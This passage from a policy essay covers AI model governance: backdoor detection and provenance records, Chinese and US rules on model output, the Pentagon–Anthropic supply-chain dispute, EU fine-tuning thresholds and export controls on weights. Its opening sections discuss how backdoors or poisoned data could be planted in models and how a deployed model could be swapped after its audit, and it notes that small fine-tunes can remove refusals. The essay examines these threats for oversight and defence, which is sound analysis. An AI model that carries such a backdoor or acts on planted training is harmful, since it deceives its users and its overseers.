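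Bulut's and Khilar's methods need a trustworthy original for comparison. They could help a ministry check a contractor's version of Kimi K3, but not K3 itself, because if Moonshot had planted something in it, there would be no clean copy to compare it with. Microsoft's scanner doesn't need an original, but the largest model in its tests had 14 billion weights, and K3 has 200 times as many.

### Proving who caused a change

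Confirming that a model has a backdoor doesn't reveal who planted it. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists foreign states, employees and terrorists among the possible attackers. A state might break into the developer's network, an employee might already have access, and a terrorist group might poison a public dataset, but the finished model could look the same in each case. An investigator needs records from the time of training to tell these cases apart.

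A developer can make such records reliable by giving every file a digital fingerprint and entering it in a log, where each entry also includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If an outside body keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint, it can detect a change to any earlier entry, because the later fingerprints would no longer match.

In a note, Forethought recommends that developers keep tamper-proof records of their training data, audit finished models, and prevent anyone from swapping a deployed model for one with different weights or a different prompt. The note's author suspected in January that the leading companies reliably did only the audits. If that is still true, an employee might find it easier to replace the model after the audit than to poison its training data.

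A log can show that a document was in the training data and which account added it, but not that the document caused a particular answer. Testing that would require retraining the model without the document and comparing the results, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier model. If the text came from the web, the log identifies the page, and the investigator still has to find out who paid for it.

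A publisher can sign a model's weights by combining the file's fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the file is the one the publisher signed, so a buyer can reject a copy that someone altered on a download site. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that a signature doesn't show how the model behaves, since a publisher can sign a backdoored model as easily as a clean one. But if someone later finds a backdoor in a signed file, the publisher can't easily blame the distributor.

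Customers of a closed model have no file to check, so they have to rely on the developer's account or on an auditor whom the developer lets in on its own terms. In October 2026 the independent evaluator METR published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. They expect different terms in future, as Anthropic has described greater access for independent evaluators. Moonshot could not veto a review of Kimi K3 by someone who had downloaded it, but that reviewer would still need Moonshot's records to trace a suspicious behaviour to its source.

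## What governments can control, before and after release

A government can compel a company to hand over its records, change a product or withdraw it. This power applies only to people and companies under the government's jurisdiction, so it weakens as a model passes from its developer to customers, to people who adapt it and finally to anyone with a copy of the weights.

### Rules about what models say

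China regulates output directly. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which require chatbots and image generators to uphold core socialist values and forbid output that incites people to subvert state power or damages national unity. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, report it and correct the fault, for example by training the model further, so the rules cover the model's weights as well as the filters around them.

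A February 2024 technical document describes how companies should test a model before they offer it to the public, and a national standard with the same purpose took effect in November 2025. The table lists the main thresholds from the 2024 document.

| What testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96 per cent acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | 90 per cent acceptable |
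| Questions that the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Questions that the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5 per cent refused |

The questions in the last row have to cover China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything political. The thresholds also allow for imprecise steering, since a model can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. Companies write their own questions, but the Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also tested models themselves.

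The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so someone running Kimi K3 in Brazil does not have to follow them. But they can still affect users abroad through the model's weights. Webster notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built in at release. Foreign users must either accept it or remove it, as Perplexity partly did with DeepSeek's R1.

The US government influences model output mainly as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and are ideologically neutral. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because a supplier broke these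 terms, the supplier may have to pay for the model's removal.

The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Suppliers must provide at least an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, such as details of system prompts and bias tests. Unlike the Chinese document, the guidance sets no pass mark.

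The word "intentionally" makes the order much weaker than it sounds. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 per cent of the answers that named a major-party candidate, but nobody has shown that OpenAI intended this, and a lean that a model picked up from web text might not violate the order. The order also does not apply to the private market, so a developer could sell agencies a version with a different system prompt and change nothing for other users. But the developer might prefer to adjust its main model, since one model is cheaper to maintain than two, and federal purchasing would then influence what ordinary users read.

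### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between the US defence department (which the administration calls the Department of War) and Anthropic shows how much pressure a powerful customer can put on a developer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had used a special version of Claude since March 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

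At a meeting on 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label.

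The two restrictions existed only in the contract. According to the court, Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. To change Claude's behaviour there, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the department and its cloud suppliers would test before approving. Anthropic's training still affected Claude's behaviour, but the company had much less control over this copy than over the version it sells to the public.

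Two courts reached opposite results on the US government's labelling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk because they applied different laws. On 27 August, a California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The statute in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and the judge found no reason to believe that Anthropic would. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label under a 2018 law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" the company might manipulate Claude's design to block uses the department considered authorised.

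Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held motive does not matter under the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Anthropic had argued that it had no remote switch. The judges replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

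That reply is correct about the technology, because a customer who wants next year's model depends on whatever the developer trains into it. But the same is true of every closed model, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. On the majority's reading, almost any AI supplier that insists on limits could be a supply chain risk. Judge Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

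On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

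So far the government has shown that it can shut out a supplier, but it has not made Anthropic retrain Claude or give up its two restrictions. The effect on other developers could be larger. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and any company that negotiates with the Pentagon now knows that it may be shut out if it refuses the terms.

### Who counts as the provider of a modified model

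The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it made the model and publishing a summary of the training data. Someone who fine-tunes such a model might also become a provider. Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, this happens when the fine-tuning uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model. The new provider's duties usually cover only the modification.

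DeepSeek-V3 shows how high this line is. Its original training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is 1.1 × 10²⁴. Full fine-tuning on 10 million tokens takes:

6 × 37 billion weights × 10 million tokens ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

(1.1 × 10²⁴) ÷ (2.2 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 500,000

A newspaper could repeat the job almost half a million times before it became a provider. To become one in a single run, it would have to train the model on nearly five trillion tokens, which would cost about $1.9 million at DeepSeek's rental price.

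Changes well below the threshold can greatly affect a model's behaviour. Waight and colleagues got Llama 2 13B to call China a democracy by training it on 64,000 scripted news articles. Assuming 1,000 tokens per article, they used 64 million tokens. Meta had trained the model on two trillion, and a third of that is about 667 billion, roughly 10,000 times what the researchers used. Removing a model's refusals can take even less training.

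If a modifier doesn't know how much computing went into the original model, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. For the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, as much as DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch.

The Commission set the threshold high because, if every fine-tune counted, a school that adapted a chatbot would have to produce much the same paperwork as a large developer. Anyone below the threshold may still have other duties under the Act, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. The rule covers companies that do something close to pretraining, and nearly everyone who alters a model's opinions or safeguards falls outside it.

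### Export controls and free speech

A government that wants to prevent such alterations could try to stop the release of the weights. The US order of June 2026 on two Claude models shows how strong export law can be against a closed model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic complied, although the legal theory is debatable because customers of a hosted model receive answers but never the weights.

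Published weights are harder to control under the same law because American export rules generally exempt technology and software that are already public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 rule in which the Biden administration tried to control the weights of some advanced closed models. The rule excluded models whose weights were public, so a developer could have needed permission to send its weights to a foreign customer but not to publish them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

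Congress or the Commerce Department could close the gap by requiring a licence before publication, but the First Amendment might prevent this. The main precedent is a case from the 1990s, when the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, share an encryption algorithm he had written or the paper describing it. According to a Lawfare article, a district court held that both the code and the paper were speech and that the export rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that it required official permission before publication.

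The disagreement is over whether a file of weights resembles Bernstein's code. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers. The article on Bernstein concludes that there is no general right to distribute weights. Another Lawfare article takes the opposite view, describing language models as models of expressive activity, made from human expression and used to produce more of it. It argues that they have a claim to the strongest protection, though its author accepts that this is contestable.

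Mark and Scher (2025) take a position between these in *Governing AI R&D*. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet they also class restrictions on open release as a prior restraint. A rule's purpose could matter as much as whether the First Amendment protects weights. A ban on releasing the weights of models that help people make pathogens would be easier to defend than a ban on releasing those of models that praise the Chinese government, because the second ban targets an opinion.

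No court has settled the question for a large language model. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, therefore recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system from the start. The Supreme Court's 1965 decision on film censorship, *Freedman v. Maryland*, suggests these might include a short deadline for the official decision, quick review by a judge, and a duty on the government to justify a refusal. A developer could tolerate a delay of a few weeks far more easily than an indefinite one.

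### American options after Kimi K3

Licences would apply to American developers, but the models that worry American officials most come from China. The US government, unlike China's, can't stop Moonshot from publishing weights, so officials have looked for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models.

*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews summary of an Axios report, lists options that the administration was considering in July, shortly after Moonshot announced K3. They included limits on government purchasing, cybersecurity warnings and adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American companies need a licence to export controlled goods. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, that an official panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms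 to the list, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

Adding these companies to the Entity List probably would not block American access to their technology, although the summary claims it effectively would. The list restricts what Americans send to a company, and downloading a public file sends it almost nothing. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is on the list. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3, and the American company Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning for it. Listing can, however, make chips harder to buy and scare off cautious customers.

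In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on companies that distilled American models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the administration had listed no company over distillation by mid-October, and *Reuters* reported on 20 November that officials had not imposed any restriction or penalty.

Reuters also described a milder plan in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. US companies that use Chinese models would have to say so on their websites. Officials at the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan, but it was unclear whether it had much support. One likely target is Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The plan relies on embarrassment, so it would mainly affect companies with famous brands.

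### For and against acting on weights

The House committees argue for acting early by comparing Chinese models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned in 2012 that the equipment was dangerous, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees think models will be harder to remove, because renamed copies are hard to trace. CNAS (2026) adds that wide adoption can spread security flaws and the Communist Party's ideology through foreign systems "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

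The comparison with Chinese telephone equipment is more useful for understanding dependence than control. A company can run a downloaded model on a machine with no connection to China, and can test or retrain it. The committees themselves say that replacing a model may take months, whereas replacing the Chinese equipment in telephone networks took years. A better argument for early action is that a release is irreversible. Testing a model before release can still prevent harm if it turns out to be dangerous, but after release defenders can only use the results to prepare.

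Opponents doubt that such limits would work. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would probably be porous and ineffective, and would damage innovation and American influence. If Washington held back only American weights, foreign users would turn to Chinese ones. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports that the companies behind the July letter used this argument against "premature restrictions". Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but says this doesn't justify exempting open models from duties to reduce foreseeable risks. The opponents have the better case against a blanket ban, but their arguments are much weaker against a safety test that applies equally to open and closed models, although an American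 test would still miss Chinese releases.

China's policy on these models therefore matters more than any American rule. The 2023 measures commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", and Xi Jinping repeated both aims in a speech in July 2026. Webster infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider them an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because China already monitors its internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests would be more likely to do so. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, which would achieve much of what American hawks want without any action by Washington.

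### What remains after the download

Once people have copies of a model's weights, a government can no longer control the weights themselves. It can still regulate the businesses that run models for others and the supply of chips, and it can control its own purchases.

Hosting companies matter because few users can run the largest models themselves. Airbnb told Reuters that the Chinese models it uses run only through approved American providers. Congress could require such providers to identify their customers, watch for attacks or drop a particular model, and could make them liable if they don't. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, also favours focusing on the firms that provide access. Liability would also shift some influence over a model's answers to the host, since a host that might have to pay for harm has good reason to add its own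 filters and instructions. But such rules would not affect attackers who use a foreign host or run the model themselves.

Chip controls affect who can train the next model and who can run a large one for millions of people. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that they did not stop DeepSeek from developing competitive open models. Another Just Security article similarly concludes that controls may delay competitors but can't determine who leads. The controls may even encourage open releases. Webster points out that Chinese start-ups lack the chips to serve their users while training new models, and a company that publishes its weights lets others supply the hardware to run them.

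Purchasing rules are the easiest to enforce because the government only has to control itself, but even that takes effort. For example, Reuters reported in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

Both purchasing and disclosure rules also need a definition of a Chinese model. Composer 2, a model from the coding tool Cursor, is built on a version of Kimi, and Thomson Reuters says it "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses. Almost every such model would still count as the original developer's if the definition were based on computing power, as in the EU's guidelines, but a well-retrained one might not if it were based on the model's answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square. A business that buys software may not know which model is inside, so a disclosure rule would have to apply to every supplier in the chain.
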